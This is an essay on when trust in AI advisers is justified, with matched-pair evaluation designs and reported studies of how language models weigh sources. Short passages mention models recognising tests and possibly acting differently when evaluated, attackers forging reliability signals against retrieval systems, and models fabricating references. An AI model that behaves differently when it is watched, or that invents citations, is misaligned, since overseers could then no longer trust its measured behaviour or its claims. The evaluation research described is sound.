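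He is surely right about the network, but it is less clear that a reliabilist can give this reason. If the network really were right about 95 per cent of strangers, Goldman's theory would seem to count its outputs as justified, however silly the idea behind it. A simpler objection is that accuracy in the test may not carry over to other places. About 40 per cent of the people in the photographs were wanted or convicted. Suppose the network classifies 95 per cent of each group correctly, and someone uses it in a city where 1 per cent of people are criminals. Of every 10,000 residents, it will label 95 criminals correctly and 495 other people wrongly, so only 16 per cent of the people it labels as criminals will be criminals. The scientific indicators help to show whether test accuracy will carry over, so they matter even to someone who cares only about how often the outputs are true.

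### Whether an indicator is a reason

Durán calls computational reliabilism externalist because the justification comes from outside the algorithm. He does not mean that the believer may be unable to access it. A nurse, for example, can read a validation study, which is external to the algorithm, and tell a colleague what it found.

If the nurse says that the hospital compared the system's doses with those given to 2,000 past patients, she gives an articulable reason. Fricker asks for this kind of reason, since it concerns the source's competence and the nurse could have it without knowing the right dose for tonight's patient. Durán and Jongsma write that reliability "provides reasons for trusting" a medical system's results. A user who cites the indicators therefore satisfies the reasons account, even though she can't explain any particular answer.

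However, Durán's definition requires the system to be reliable and its developers to have built and maintained it in accordance with the indicators, but it doesn't require the user to know about them. Suppose a second nurse started work yesterday and uses the system only because it was open on the screen. She is as justified as her colleague by this definition, whereas Fricker would say that only the colleague is justified. Goldberg would ask whether the new nurse would notice if something were wrong. If she would enter any number the screen displayed, she is in the same position as Polyanna. Computational reliabilism thus gives users good reasons if they look for them, but Durán's definition doesn't require individual users to have reasons or to monitor the system.

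Most people who use a chatbot have never seen a validation study of it. At best they have heard, often from the company that sells it, that it scored well on some test. This is still a reason to trust the chatbot, but it depends on the word of an interested party. If they ask the chatbot how accurate it is, they are checking a source against itself, like the driver who tested her petrol gauge by reading it.

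Even a well-documented reason to trust a system may not apply where the user is. According to Durán, IBM's Watson for Oncology succeeded in the United States, but only a fraction of its outputs matched the best diagnoses of local doctors in South Korea and Denmark. A doctor in Copenhagen could have cited the American record in good faith while relying on a system that worked badly in Denmark.

### Rare but serious errors

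Humphreys was a reliabilist about computation, but in a recorded talk in 2020 he argued that reliabilists overlook the seriousness of errors when they count only how often a system is right. An error may be so rare that it hardly changes a system's success rate, yet so serious that we should stop calling the system reliable. He called such errors *statistically insignificant but serious errors*. Durán's examples include a face-recognition system that almost always identifies the right suspect but once puts an innocent person at the scene of a crime.

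Durán also cites the first Ariane 5 rocket, which failed about 37 seconds after launch. The number for its horizontal velocity was too large for the format in which the guidance software stored it. Engineers had reused the software from Ariane 4 without adequately checking that it suited the new rocket's flight path. Durán considers the failure statistically insignificant because the software had worked on every earlier flight and in testing. But that depends on which flights one counts. On the Ariane 5, the software had failed once in one attempt, and it would presumably have failed again on the same path. This is the generality problem again, and it suggests that some errors seem rare only because the situation in which they are common had not come up before.

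Durán replies to Humphreys with four conditions for keeping, suspending or revising one's confidence in a system after a serious error:

- *Bad luck.* If the error was random, the system may still be reliable. One way to find out is to run it again under similar conditions, because an identical error suggests a systematic fault.
- *Changed conditions.* If the error arose because conditions had changed, as when people began wearing masks in front of face-recognition cameras, users should suspend their confidence until the old conditions return or somebody adapts the system.
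- *A better indicator.* If people were relying on the wrong indicator, as with the network that judged criminality from faces, they must give it up when a better one becomes available.
- *Expert debate.* If nobody had thought of the relevant indicator, the judgement of the expert community can override the others. A risk-scoring system called NarxCare wrongly flagged a patient as a drug misuser because her pets' prescriptions were under her name, and doctors could have discovered this by checking her history.

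These are sensible rules for revising an opinion, but some offer weak protection. An error that occurs at random in one run out of a hundred will almost certainly not recur on the second run, yet a hospital with 1,000 patients would see it about ten times. And nobody could rerun the Ariane launch, as a reviewer pointed out. Durán answered that the case belongs under the third condition, since the engineers needed a better indicator. The other three conditions mostly apply after someone has relied on the bad answer. Durán accepts that they won't cover every case, and complains that Humphreys seems to expect more certainty than any theory of knowledge can provide.

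Good grounds for believing an AI's advice may not be enough to justify acting on it. Suppose dose-AI is right 9,999 times in 10,000. The nurse has excellent grounds for believing tonight's dose, but if a wrong dose could kill, the hospital may still want someone to check each dose. Durán and Jongsma make a similar distinction when they argue that a doctor can be justified in trusting a result without being justified in acting on it. A reliabilist can accept that the severity of an error affects how much checking is worthwhile without changing their theory of justification.

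Humphreys's objection has more force when the error reveals how the system works. Durán describes an image classifier that labelled a husky as a wolf because there was snow in the background. That mistake shows that the classifier was responding to snow, so its good record depended on photographs of wolves usually having snow in them. A pharmacist who recommends a thousand times the right dose similarly gives us much more reason to doubt his understanding than one who is 5 per cent out. A single egregious error can therefore be strong evidence about future performance, even if it barely changes average accuracy.

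### Which signs of competence survive

People treat an expert's clear and confident explanation as a sign of competence. Kubsch (2026), in *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science*, argues that this sign is unreliable with AI systems, whose fluent prose reads as trustworthy whether or not it is. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) reports related evidence from 38 language models that answered graduate economics problems with and without a red herring in the question. When the models had to explain their answers to the ordinary versions, 86 per cent of the explanations were coherent, but only 58 per cent had correct reasoning. With the red herring, correct reasoning fell to 46 per cent, while coherence hardly changed, at 85 per cent. A reader who judged the explanations by their coherence would hardly have noticed that the models were doing worse.

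References are also a poor sign of reliability unless someone looks them up. Kubsch cites a check of research proposals that a leading model drafted without access to the literature, in which 44.5 per cent of the references were fabricated. A human author who lists forty papers has probably at least seen them, and readers are used to assuming this.

A reader can still compare an answer with what she already knows. Kubsch uses two terms from signal detection, the study of how well people tell a signal from noise. *Sensitivity* is how well the reader tells sound answers from unsound ones, and the *criterion* is how much suspicion it takes before she questions an answer. A warning that AI systems make mistakes may change her criterion, but her sensitivity depends largely on what she knows about the subject. The people who most need advice are therefore often the least able to check it, so Kubsch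 expects AI to widen the gap between well-prepared and badly prepared students.

Track records can also justify trust, but they have to be specific. On the ordinary economics problems, the best of the 38 models was right 83 per cent of the time, the median model 58 per cent and the worst 27 per cent. Accuracy varied even more between problems, from one that nearly every model solved to one that almost none did. Someone who has had good advice from one AI model has therefore learned little about the next model, and perhaps not much about the same model's answer to a different question.

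Accuracy alone also doesn't show how often a model guesses. Suppose two advisers each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. The first answers the other 40 wrongly, while the second answers 4 wrongly and says it can't answer the remaining 36. Both are 60 per cent accurate, but the first adviser's answers are wrong 40 per cent of the time, compared with about 6 per cent for the second. Someone deciding whether to believe an answer needs to know this error rate, and can't estimate it from how confident the answers sound.

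### Whether explanations help people reject wrong answers

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested what happens when users can follow an explanation but can't solve the problem themselves. They gave high-school graduates mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a difficult entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. Each participant saw eight problems with an AI's answers, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each answer they judged correctly.

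There were five groups of 25 people. One saw only the answers. The others also saw the model's full reasoning trace (the text it produces while working towards an answer), a summary of that trace, an argument in favour of the answer, or arguments for and against it. The rates below follow from the results that Palod and colleagues report:

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination |
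|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 8 points |
| Summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% | 12 points |
| Argument in favour | 75% | 58% | 17 points |
| Full reasoning trace | 76% | 55% | 21 points |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 21 points |

People who saw only the answer distinguished right answers from wrong ones about as poorly as Bond and DePaulo's judges distinguished truths from lies. Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations persuade users without informing them. But in their data, people who read a trace accepted 15 points more of the right answers and only 2 points more of the wrong ones, so the traces did improve discrimination. They didn't help people *reject* wrong answers, though. Only the arguments for and against noticeably lowered the acceptance of wrong answers, by 6 points, and with about 100 judgements of wrong answers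 in each group, a difference of that size could easily be chance.

The result also depends on half the answers being wrong. Palod and colleagues chose that proportion because people who trust everything do well when the AI is nearly always right. If the AI were right 90 per cent of the time and readers of the two-sided arguments judged as they did in the study, then out of 1,000 answers they would reject 53 of the 100 wrong ones and 291 of the 900 right ones.

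Showing people the underlying evidence may work better than explaining the answer. Palod and colleagues report that Kim and colleagues found that explanations made people rely more on a model's answers, whether right or wrong, while listing sources made them rely less on the wrong ones. But participants opened at least one source only 22 to 28 per cent of the time. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, suspect that the sources' credibility helped more than their contents did. The experimenters had chosen good sources, so a list of respectable sources under a false answer might have reassured people just as much.

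Warren and colleagues made the evidence easier to reach. Their 208 participants each saw eight claims, each with an AI system's verdict, a certainty score and two documents they could open on the same screen. Some participants also got an explanation of the verdict or of the system's uncertainty. All participants had five minutes per claim to decide whether to use the verdict or ask for more research. They named the documents as the most useful information whether the AI was right or wrong. They used the documents less when they had an explanation to read, and people who trusted the system more tended to rely more on its explanations.

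These findings mostly concern what people consulted, and someone can read a document without catching the error in the verdict. But they suggest that an explanation can take the place of checking, especially for users who already trust the system. Participants also tried to work out how reliable the documents' sources were, even though the researchers had removed the sources' names. In an early trial without a time limit, people often concentrated on the documents and ignored the AI, which avoids its errors but also gives up most of its benefit.

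### Who answers for the answer

A chatbot can't feel ashamed or fear for its reputation, as a human speaker can. Many philosophers would say that we can only rely on it, not trust it, because trust is something the other party can betray. Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, survey this debate, including the view that people who say they trust an AI system are really trusting its designers and developers.

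Koskinen explains that people who cross a bridge trust the engineers who built it, and those engineers understand why it stands up. This arrangement works well for bridges, but she thinks it breaks down for essentially opaque systems because nobody understands them well enough to take full, informed responsibility. Scientists who depend on such a system have nobody behind it whom they can trust in the usual way. She objects that Durán and Formanek show only how to establish reliability, without addressing agency or responsibility.

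Koskinen may be asking for more understanding than trust requires. A company can take responsibility for testing a medicine honestly even if nobody knows exactly how the medicine works, and a developer could do the same for an AI system. Users would then trust the developer to have run the tests and reported the failures. Koskinen's worry about value judgements would remain, because training may have fixed how many false alarms the system gives for each cancer it misses without anyone deciding what trade-off is acceptable.

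The loss of reputation also affects developers differently from human speakers. A man who lies about posting a contract chose to lie, and he may hesitate to lie again if his client finds out. A chatbot's developer didn't choose the wrong answer it gave one user, and the user may never discover or report it. Public failures and lost customers can give a company a reason to lower its overall error rate, but they can't lead anyone to take more care over a particular answer. If customers can't recognise wrong answers and prefer fluent ones, a company could even improve its reputation by making its system more fluent rather than more accurate.

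Human institutions fail in this way too. Durán and Pozzi mention Zholia Alemi, who practised as a psychiatrist for more than 20 years without medical qualifications before a court found her guilty of fraud. Her patients had no way of knowing, but once somebody checked her credentials, it was clear who had deceived them. With a chat answer, it may be hard even to trace a claim to its source. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends technical systems for recording provenance, along with AI systems whose competence people can test and whose claims they can disprove if they are false.

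### Who should monitor

Kubsch wants the user to do the monitoring, because a safe classroom tool protects students only in the classroom, whereas students who have learned to question answers can do so with any system. This is a good reason to teach the habit but a weaker reason to depend on it, since Palod's participants were bad at recognising wrong answers even when they had money at stake.

Individual users also see too few cases to judge a system's reliability. Suppose an update raises the share of wrong answers from 1 to 5 per cent. A nurse who asks 20 questions has more than a one-in-three chance of seeing no errors, even if she would recognise every one. A hospital that compares 2,000 answers with what later happened to the patients should find about 100 errors, up from 20 before the update. It can also discover that a system works badly on its own patients, as the hospitals that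 tried Watson for Oncology did, and it has the authority to stop using the system.

An outside evaluator is better placed to compare systems before a hospital buys one. *Wrong and More Confident* draws on about 45,000 responses from 38 models, far more than any user could grade. A hospital that has already paid for a system may not want to find faults in it, and its developer has even less reason to publish them. But outside evaluators don't know how people will use a system, and their results can go out of date when the developer changes it.

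The user can still contribute, because she can see the particular case. Durán describes a network that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk. The figures were accurate, but doctors assumed the network was predicting risk under the same care for everyone, when patients with different backgrounds were getting different care. An overall accuracy score wouldn't have shown a doctor that it was risky to send such a patient home, but knowing how the ward treats asthma might have.

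Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026), in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, argue that a system must make this kind of checking possible. It should show the user the limits of its competence and what to do about them, link each claim to evidence she can inspect, and let her challenge the result. They point out that a user can accept a correct answer merely because the interface encouraged her to, and a test that records only whether users accept right answers and reject wrong ones would count that as a success.

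It would be sensible for outside evaluators to compare systems, for the hospital to track how its own system performs, and for the nurse to notice when an answer doesn't fit her patient. Her trust would then depend largely on other people's checks, much as a young child relies on parents to keep bad informants away. Unlike the child, though, she can ask the hospital when it last checked the system and what it found.

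## How to test whether a recipient would notice unreliability

Fricker's condition concerns what a recipient would do if there were signs of untrustworthiness, and on most days there aren't any. Watching Polyanna believe an honest speaker therefore doesn't show whether she would have believed a liar. Similarly, a hospital that only counts how often its AI system is right won't learn whether the nurses would notice if the system went wrong.

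An evaluator can give the recipient the same claim from a trustworthy source and an untrustworthy one, then compare the responses. The two cases should differ only in a sign that the second source is unreliable. The evaluator doesn't ask the recipient for an explanation, so this tests what the monitoring account requires.

### Building matched pairs

The evaluator should first describe which sources the recipient uses, on which topics, and what kinds of unreliable source it might easily meet. On a hospital ward, the list of unreliable sources might include superseded guidelines, a manufacturer's brochure and a colleague's half-remembered figure, but probably not a forged copy of the national drug guide. The test result will depend on this list, just as Ella's result would depend on her school.

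The next step is to write the pairs. Suppose the claim is that patients with weak kidneys need half the usual dose of Quorvane, an invented drug. The drug should be invented, or at least obscure, because a recipient who already knows the right dose can judge the claim and ignore the source. Both versions make this claim in the same words, so a check of the claim against what the recipient already believes can't produce a difference between them. Each pair varies a single sign:

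| Sign | Reliable version | Unreliable version |
|---|---|---|
| Track record | 7 of the source's last 8 checked statements were right | 4 of the last 8 were right |
| Conflict of interest | The author has no stake in the drug | The author sells a rival drug |
| Internal inconsistency | The document's dosing table agrees with the claim | The dosing table gives another figure for the same patients |
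| Shared origin | Two reports rest on separate trials | Two reports rest on the same trial |
| A good source that turns bad | 15 of 20 statements right, with the errors spread out | 15 of 20 right, with all five errors at the end |

If the unreliable version had a bad record, a conflict of interest and several spelling mistakes, the recipient might react only to the spelling. The last row keeps the number of errors the same, so a recipient that only counts errors will treat the two versions alike. The track-record figures come from *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026), in which Zhang, Jiang and Lu gave language models two conflicting reports and then swapped the sources' records. The swap also helps distinguish a preference for the better record from a preference for whichever source came first.

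Some pairs should differ in a way that doesn't matter, such as the author's surname. Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, wrote 36 pairs of histories in which a partner did well or badly. The best response changes with the history in 31 pairs and stays the same in the other five. A recipient that reacts to every difference would fail those five.

Even a change in the right direction may be the wrong size. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, use a standard that makes the right size exact for multiple-choice questions. Suppose there are four options and a source recommends option X. The source is right with probability *r*, and when it is wrong it picks one of the three wrong options at random. The chance of hearing "X" is then *r* if X is correct and (1 − *r*) ÷ 3 if some other option is. The recipient should therefore multiply the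 odds that X is correct by

3*r* ÷ (1 − *r*)

The likelihood ratio is 17 for a source that is right 85 per cent of the time and 2 for one that is right 40 per cent of the time. At 25 per cent it is 1, so the advice should change nothing, and below that it counts against X. A recipient who began by giving X an even chance should end up 94 per cent confident after hearing from the better source and 67 per cent after the worse. If it ended up at 94 and 90 per cent instead, it noticed the difference but hardly used it.

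The evaluator also has to decide in advance what counts as accepting a claim. A nurse might give the dose, refuse to give it, or ring the pharmacy before giving it. Su, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents*, record a fact-checking program's verdict, its confidence and whether it asks for more evidence. They argue that a label marking a source as unreliable should affect the confidence and the request, while the verdict should depend on the content of the evidence. That is reasonable if the document contains something a reader can assess, such as a table of trial results. If it contains only an assertion, the source's reliability is most of the evidence, so the verdict should depend on the label too. Su and colleagues allow that other rules are defensible, and they count a switch to "not enough information" separately from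 a switch between true and false.

### Recipients A and B

Suppose recipient A accepts 95 per cent of the claims from reliable sources and 90 per cent of those from unreliable sources, while recipient B accepts 95 per cent and 20 per cent respectively. A's discrimination, the difference between its two rates, is 5 percentage points, and B's is 75.

To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that reliable sources say only true things and unreliable sources only false ones. The formula for accepted claims then gives these results, with blind trust for comparison:

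| | A | B | Blind trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% of claims good: accepted claims that are true | 95.3% | 98.9% | 95% |
| 95% of claims good: claims judged correctly | 90.8% | 94.3% | 95% |
| 50% of claims good: accepted claims that are true | 51.4% | 82.6% | 50% |
| 50% of claims good: claims judged correctly | 52.5% | 87.5% | 50% |

When 95 per cent of claims are true, ordinary accuracy hides most of the difference between A and B, and blind trust is more accurate than either. Out of 2,000 claims, B wrongly rejects 95 true ones and accepts 20 false ones, for a total of 115 mistakes, while blind trust makes 100. A hospital that ranked recipients by their accuracy on an ordinary week's claims would therefore choose Polyanna, and would discover its mistake when the sources got worse.

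Matched pairs show the difference between A and B with few cases because half of the versions are unreliable by design, whereas 40 claims from an ordinary week would include only about two unreliable ones. Over 40 pairs, A and B would each accept about 38 of the reliable versions, but A would accept about 36 of the unreliable versions and B only about 8.

### Lower trust is not better judgement

Suppose the hospital warns A that many sources are unreliable, and A's acceptance rate falls from 95 to 65 per cent for good claims and from 90 to 60 per cent for bad ones. This is mostly blanket scepticism, because A's discrimination (the gap between the two rates) is still 5 points. Where half the claims are good, the share of accepted claims that are true rises only from 51 to 52 per cent. In a test that included only unreliable sources, the change would look like a large improvement, because A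 now rejects 40 per cent of bad claims instead of 10.

*Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment* (Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke, 2023) describes an experiment on short videos that teach people to spot manipulative techniques. Afterwards, viewers were better at naming the technique in a manipulative statement. But every statement was manipulative, so the experiment couldn't show whether the videos had also led people to see manipulation where there was none.

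In *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024) showed 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong fact-checks, tips for judging news, or news coverage of misinformation, then asked them to rate the accuracy of both true and false claims. Among Americans, news coverage that warned of misinformation without mentioning its rarity lowered ratings by 0.14 points on a four-point scale for false claims and 0.13 for true ones. Of the six treatments, only the two kinds of fact-check improved Americans' ability to tell true claims from false. In Poland, no treatment improved this ability, and the same news coverage reduced it.

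Subtracting one rate from the other therefore catches the crudest error, but the difference also depends on how readily a recipient accepts things. Higham and colleagues imagine judges who rate items from 1 to 7 and whose impressions of true and false items overlap a good deal. If the judges accept everything they rate 3 or higher, they will accept 98 per cent of true items and 84 per cent of false ones, a difference of 14 points. If their impressions stay the same but they accept only items they rate 5 or higher, they will accept 50 per cent of true items and 16 per cent of false ones, a difference of 34 points.

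An evaluator should therefore report both acceptance rates and the difference between them. If recipients also rate their confidence, Higham and colleagues recommend using the *area under the ROC curve*. This is the chance that a randomly chosen true item gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgement scores 1. The imaginary judges score about 0.74, whatever rating they require before accepting an item.

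### People, AI advisers and retrieval systems

When a nurse uses an AI adviser, the adviser is the source and the nurse is the recipient. The evaluator could show her a recommended dose with a note that the adviser had been right in 19 of its last 20 cases on the ward, or in only 12. The evaluator can't show her both versions for the same patient, because she would recognise the patient. The evaluator could assign the versions at random to different nurses, but that would only measure how nurses respond on average. To test one nurse, the evaluator could show her recommendations for many different patients, half with each kind of note.

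The signs of unreliability used in the test must also be available at work. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people adjusted to an adviser's quality only when they learned the correct answers. Without that feedback, an adviser that had always been wrong was as persuasive as one that had always been right. Nurses who did well with the note on the screen might therefore do badly on a ward where nobody keeps such a record. The test would still be useful, since it would suggest that the hospital should start keeping one.

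When an AI adviser has to weigh sources itself, it is the recipient. The evaluator can give the same model both versions in separate conversations, with no memory of the other, which is impossible with a nurse. This is about as close as possible to observing a counterfactual. Because a model's answers vary between runs, the evaluator should repeat each version many times. Guo and colleagues ran some of theirs 500 times.

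Fricker's conditional requires a recipient to notice signs of unreliability and respond to them, and an evaluator can test these separately. Zhang and colleagues ask a model in one conversation which source has the better record, and in another which report it believes. A model that can't answer the first question may need clearer information about its sources. A model that answers it correctly but believes the same report regardless of the records is more like the traveller who smells drink on a man's breath and believes him anyway.

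A *retrieval system* fetches documents and bases its answer on them, so it can go wrong when it searches or when it reads. To test the reading, the evaluator fixes the documents and changes only the publisher, the date or the reliability label. To test the whole system, the evaluator adds unreliable documents to the collection and lets the system search. The two tests can give different results. If the search step never fetches the rival manufacturer's brochure, the answers will be good even if the model that reads the documents would accept any claim it read. But the search step can't protect that model if a user pastes the brochure into the conversation.

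### What a clean pass supports

Suppose a recipient rejects the unreliable version in every case of a test. Its failure rate, meaning the share of such cases in which it would accept the unreliable version, may still not be zero. If the rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5 per cent when

*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 cases without a failure, the evaluator can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent. After 30 cases the limit is 10 per cent. Very small tests are worse than they look. Recipient B, which accepts one unreliable claim in five, would get through ten cases without a failure about 11 per cent of the time. One of the models that Chu and Huang tested chose correctly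 in all 36 of their pairs, and by a slightly more cautious formula they could conclude only that its true score was probably above 90.4 per cent.

Medical researchers use the same rule when a trial finds no cases of a side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises them to ask how many patients took part and how thoroughly anyone looked for side effects. An evaluator should ask the same questions, because if the grader misses half of the failures, the limit doubles to 6 ÷ *n*.

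The cases must also be independent. If a tester writes 30 pairs and makes the other 270 by changing the names, a recipient that handles one pair well will probably handle its nine copies well too, so the limit may be nearer to 3 ÷ 30 than to 3 ÷ 300.

Above all, the limit holds only for cases drawn in the same way as those in the test. If all 300 cases concerned conflicts of interest, the result is no evidence of whether the recipient would notice outdated guidelines. EFFECTIVE FILTER requires a failure rate of zero across the whole environment, which no finite number of cases can show. A recipient that rejects everything will never fail, so a test with no failures means little unless the evaluator also reports how many reliable versions the recipient accepted.

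### Threats to validity

An evaluator can bias the test by choosing signs of unreliability that are glaring or very subtle. Fricker rules out requiring recipients to catch a perfect liar whose motives they have no reason to suspect. If knowledge required that, nobody would learn anything from testimony, just as nobody would learn anything by sight if they had to see through the illusions of an all-powerful demon. In a written test, the perfect liar's version would also be word for word the same as the honest one, so no recipient could tell them apart. For signs between the extremes, the evaluator can take cases from records of what has gone wrong in the setting, and settle the list before seeing any results. It also helps to vary the strength of a sign, for example by giving sources records of four, five, six and seven out of eight, and to report where the recipient begins to respond.

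Attackers don't choose their cases at random. A recipient that passes all 300 test cases could still have a failure rate of 1 per cent, and someone who tries 300 different false documents against such a recipient has a 95 per cent chance that at least one will succeed. Attackers can also forge signs of reliability. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon, 2026) tests a search method that favours credible sources, but limits its conclusion to attacks in which the document's metadata reveals that the source is poor. An evaluator who is worried about attackers should employ people to attack the recipient and report the results separately from the ordinary failure rate.

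A sign of unreliability can also give away the answer. In the data that Su and colleagues used to train their fact-checkers, the correct verdict was "refuted" for every claim with a low-reliability source. A program could learn that "low" means "false", and would then seem very good at judging sources on a test with the same flaw. Matched pairs avoid this problem because the same claim appears with both kinds of source, but the evaluator may still have made the unreliable versions clumsier or longer. One way to check is to remove the intended sign and see whether a fresh recipient still treats the versions differently.

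Often nobody knows whether the claims are true. Matched pairs also reduce this problem, because the evaluator only has to compare how the recipient responds to the two versions. In most of their tests of belief, Zhang and colleagues leave the disputed fact open and measure only how far the model's choice moves. The evaluator must still know which source is more reliable. Su and colleagues labelled real websites using a media-rating service, a hand-made list of about 150 sites and rules based on web-address endings. A recipient that disagreed with the rating service about a newspaper would be marked down even if it was right. Invented sources with stated records avoid this problem, but few real sources have such records.

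The test itself may also change how carefully a recipient monitors. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* combined studies with 194,438 participants and found that people rate true news as much more accurate than false news when asked to judge it. They may not make the effort when nobody asks. A recipient may also grow suspicious simply because the test contains so many bad sources. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* suggests that some of the general scepticism researchers have measured may arise because their studies contained more false items than true ones. Matched pairs are half unreliable, which is still far more than most people meet in a normal week.

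AI models may behave differently if they recognise a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) found that 12 models could distinguish records of tests from records of real use, with areas under the ROC curve of 0.76 to 0.89. Recognition alone shouldn't create a difference within a pair, since both versions look equally artificial. But a model that suspects a test may search for the planted flaw and find signs it would overlook in ordinary work. The evaluator can make this less likely by hiding the cases among real requests and keeping unreliable sources as rare as they normally are. This makes the test much longer, because if one claim in twenty is bad, it takes about 6,000 requests to include 300 bad ones.

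## What language models do when sources differ in reliability

A language model can name the more reliable of two sources and then choose between their reports as though reliability made no difference. Zhang and colleagues found this in several of the 13 models they tested by swapping the sources' track records. They wrote 500 fictional scenarios about questions such as where something is, who has custody of it or which version is current. In the swap test, two observers disagree, one with seven correct reports out of eight and the other with four, and nothing in the scenario establishes who is right.

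Suppose the first observer reports A and the second reports B. The effect of the swap is how much more often a model chooses B when the second observer has the better record than when the first does. A model that always follows the better record scores 100 points, and one that ignores the records scores 0. These are the results for eight of the models on the 300 most tightly controlled scenarios:

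| Model | Names the better source | Effect of swapping the records |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 points |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 points |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 99.7% | 4.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.2% | 0.7 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0 points |

The other five models were smaller and worse at naming the better source, and none of them responded to the swap by more than 9 points.

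If the records are all there is to go on, the odds in favour of the better observer's report are

(7/8 × 1/2) ÷ (1/8 × 1/2) = 7

to 1. A recipient who has to choose should therefore follow that observer every time, and will be wrong about one time in eight. Eight earlier reports are a small sample, so the true odds may be lower, but they still favour the same observer.

Qwen3.8-27B's 99.5 per cent overstates what the model could extract from the records. When both observers had equal records, it recognised the tie at most 3 per cent of the time, compared with 99 per cent for GPT-6 Sol. But choosing between unequal records doesn't require recognising ties, and the swap still had zero effect in the scenarios where Qwen3.8-27B had correctly named the better observer both times. A more serious problem for comparing the models is that Zhang and colleagues ran the Qwen models with step-by-step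 reasoning switched off and the commercial models on their makers' own settings, which may account for some of the gap.

An ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the difference, because all eight models answered correctly at least 96 per cent of the time when the scenario included a trusted record of the true state.

### What models follow instead

Qwen3.5-27B was 44 points more likely to choose a report if it came second in the text, although the order has no bearing on which report is true. It was also 52 points more likely to choose a report if the event in it happened at noon rather than at eight in the morning, which is more sensible because the question was about the situation at two in the afternoon. For GPT-6 Sol, the time of the event made a difference of almost 100 points, and the order of the text made almost none. *When Text and Numbers Disagree* (2026), which tested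 models on conflicts between written summaries, figures and forecasts, also found that models followed recency more consistently than explicit information about reliability.

Zhang and colleagues also varied whether several reports came from separate observations or from a single one. Separate observations should usually count for more. In the main test, GPT-5.4's choices shifted by 70 points and GPT-6 Sol's by only 0.7. This looks like a serious weakness in GPT-6 Sol, the model that did best on track records.

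The explanation is probably arithmetical, because the same test also varied the observers' track records, which alone shifted GPT-6 Sol's choices by 94 points. A share can't go below 0 or above 100 per cent, so in a balanced design no other factor could have shifted its choices by more than about 6 points. A different test held the number of messages and messengers constant, and varied only whether they passed on one observation or two. This shifted GPT-6 Sol's choices by 42 points. The model does respond to independence, but the track record overrides it. That may be right in some cases, because observers who are right half the time about a question with two possible answers provide no information, whether there are one or two of them.

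### How much weight a source gets

Older models already responded to how credible a source sounded. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o evidence from either a reputable source or an anonymous post. Both models stated more confidence with the reputable source but weren't consistently more accurate. There was little reason to expect greater accuracy, since both versions of the evidence contained the right answer.

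Guo and colleagues measured how much three small open models respond to different sources. They added a line to multiple-choice questions saying that a professor, "my friend" or "my dog" thought the answer was X. Over most of the range of probabilities a model initially gave X, each source multiplied the odds of X by about the same factor and left the relative chances of the other answers nearly unchanged. A rational recipient's response would also have this form.

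The models still weighted the sources by the wrong amounts. The professor influenced them most, but the friend influenced them about as much as the dog did. Guo and colleagues also told two of the models how accurate the source was. Both moved towards the suggested answer even when the prompt described the source as no better than chance, or as never right. They also moved slightly towards it when the source was openly malicious, and a warning not to trust a quoted source reduced its influence without eliminating it. The models could move away from X when the hint was that the answer was *not* X, but they apparently failed to work out that an answer from a source that is always wrong must be wrong.

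Training may be partly responsible. Guo and colleagues trained a small artificial model on two sources, one informative and one worthless, and then rewarded it equally for following either. It followed the informative source more, but also learned to follow the worthless one. The habit could arise this way, but the experiment doesn't show that it did in the three open models.

Larger models differ widely in how often they adopt a source's wrong answer. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) tested models with a source that recommended a wrong answer and was described in the prompt as right 20, 50 or 90 per cent of the time. Gemma adopted the wrong answer in 1.3 per cent of cases at the lowest stated reliability and 58.6 per cent at the highest, while GPT-5.4's rate stayed between roughly 4 and 14 per cent. GPT-5.4 did worse in *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026), where a "verified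 source" endorsed wrong answers to questions that the model otherwise got right. It switched to the wrong answer on 44.7 per cent of these questions, compared with 87.5 per cent for Grok-4.20 and 0.6 per cent for Gemini-3.1-Pro.

These figures don't measure whether the models can tell accurate sources from inaccurate ones, because the sources were always wrong. Gemma's rise would be appropriate if it was unsure of the answer. Gemini's near-zero rate could come from justified confidence or from ignoring sources entirely.

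### Real news outlets

Stated percentages are rare outside experiments, and a recipient usually has to know something about the source already. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, tested this with 132 real news outlets and 13 models, the newest being GPT-5. They asked each model a question with a numerical answer, such as Angola's ratio of teachers to pupils in 1984. They then told the model that an outlet had given a figure, which was the true value multiplied by 1/3, 1/2, 1, 2 or 3, and asked again.

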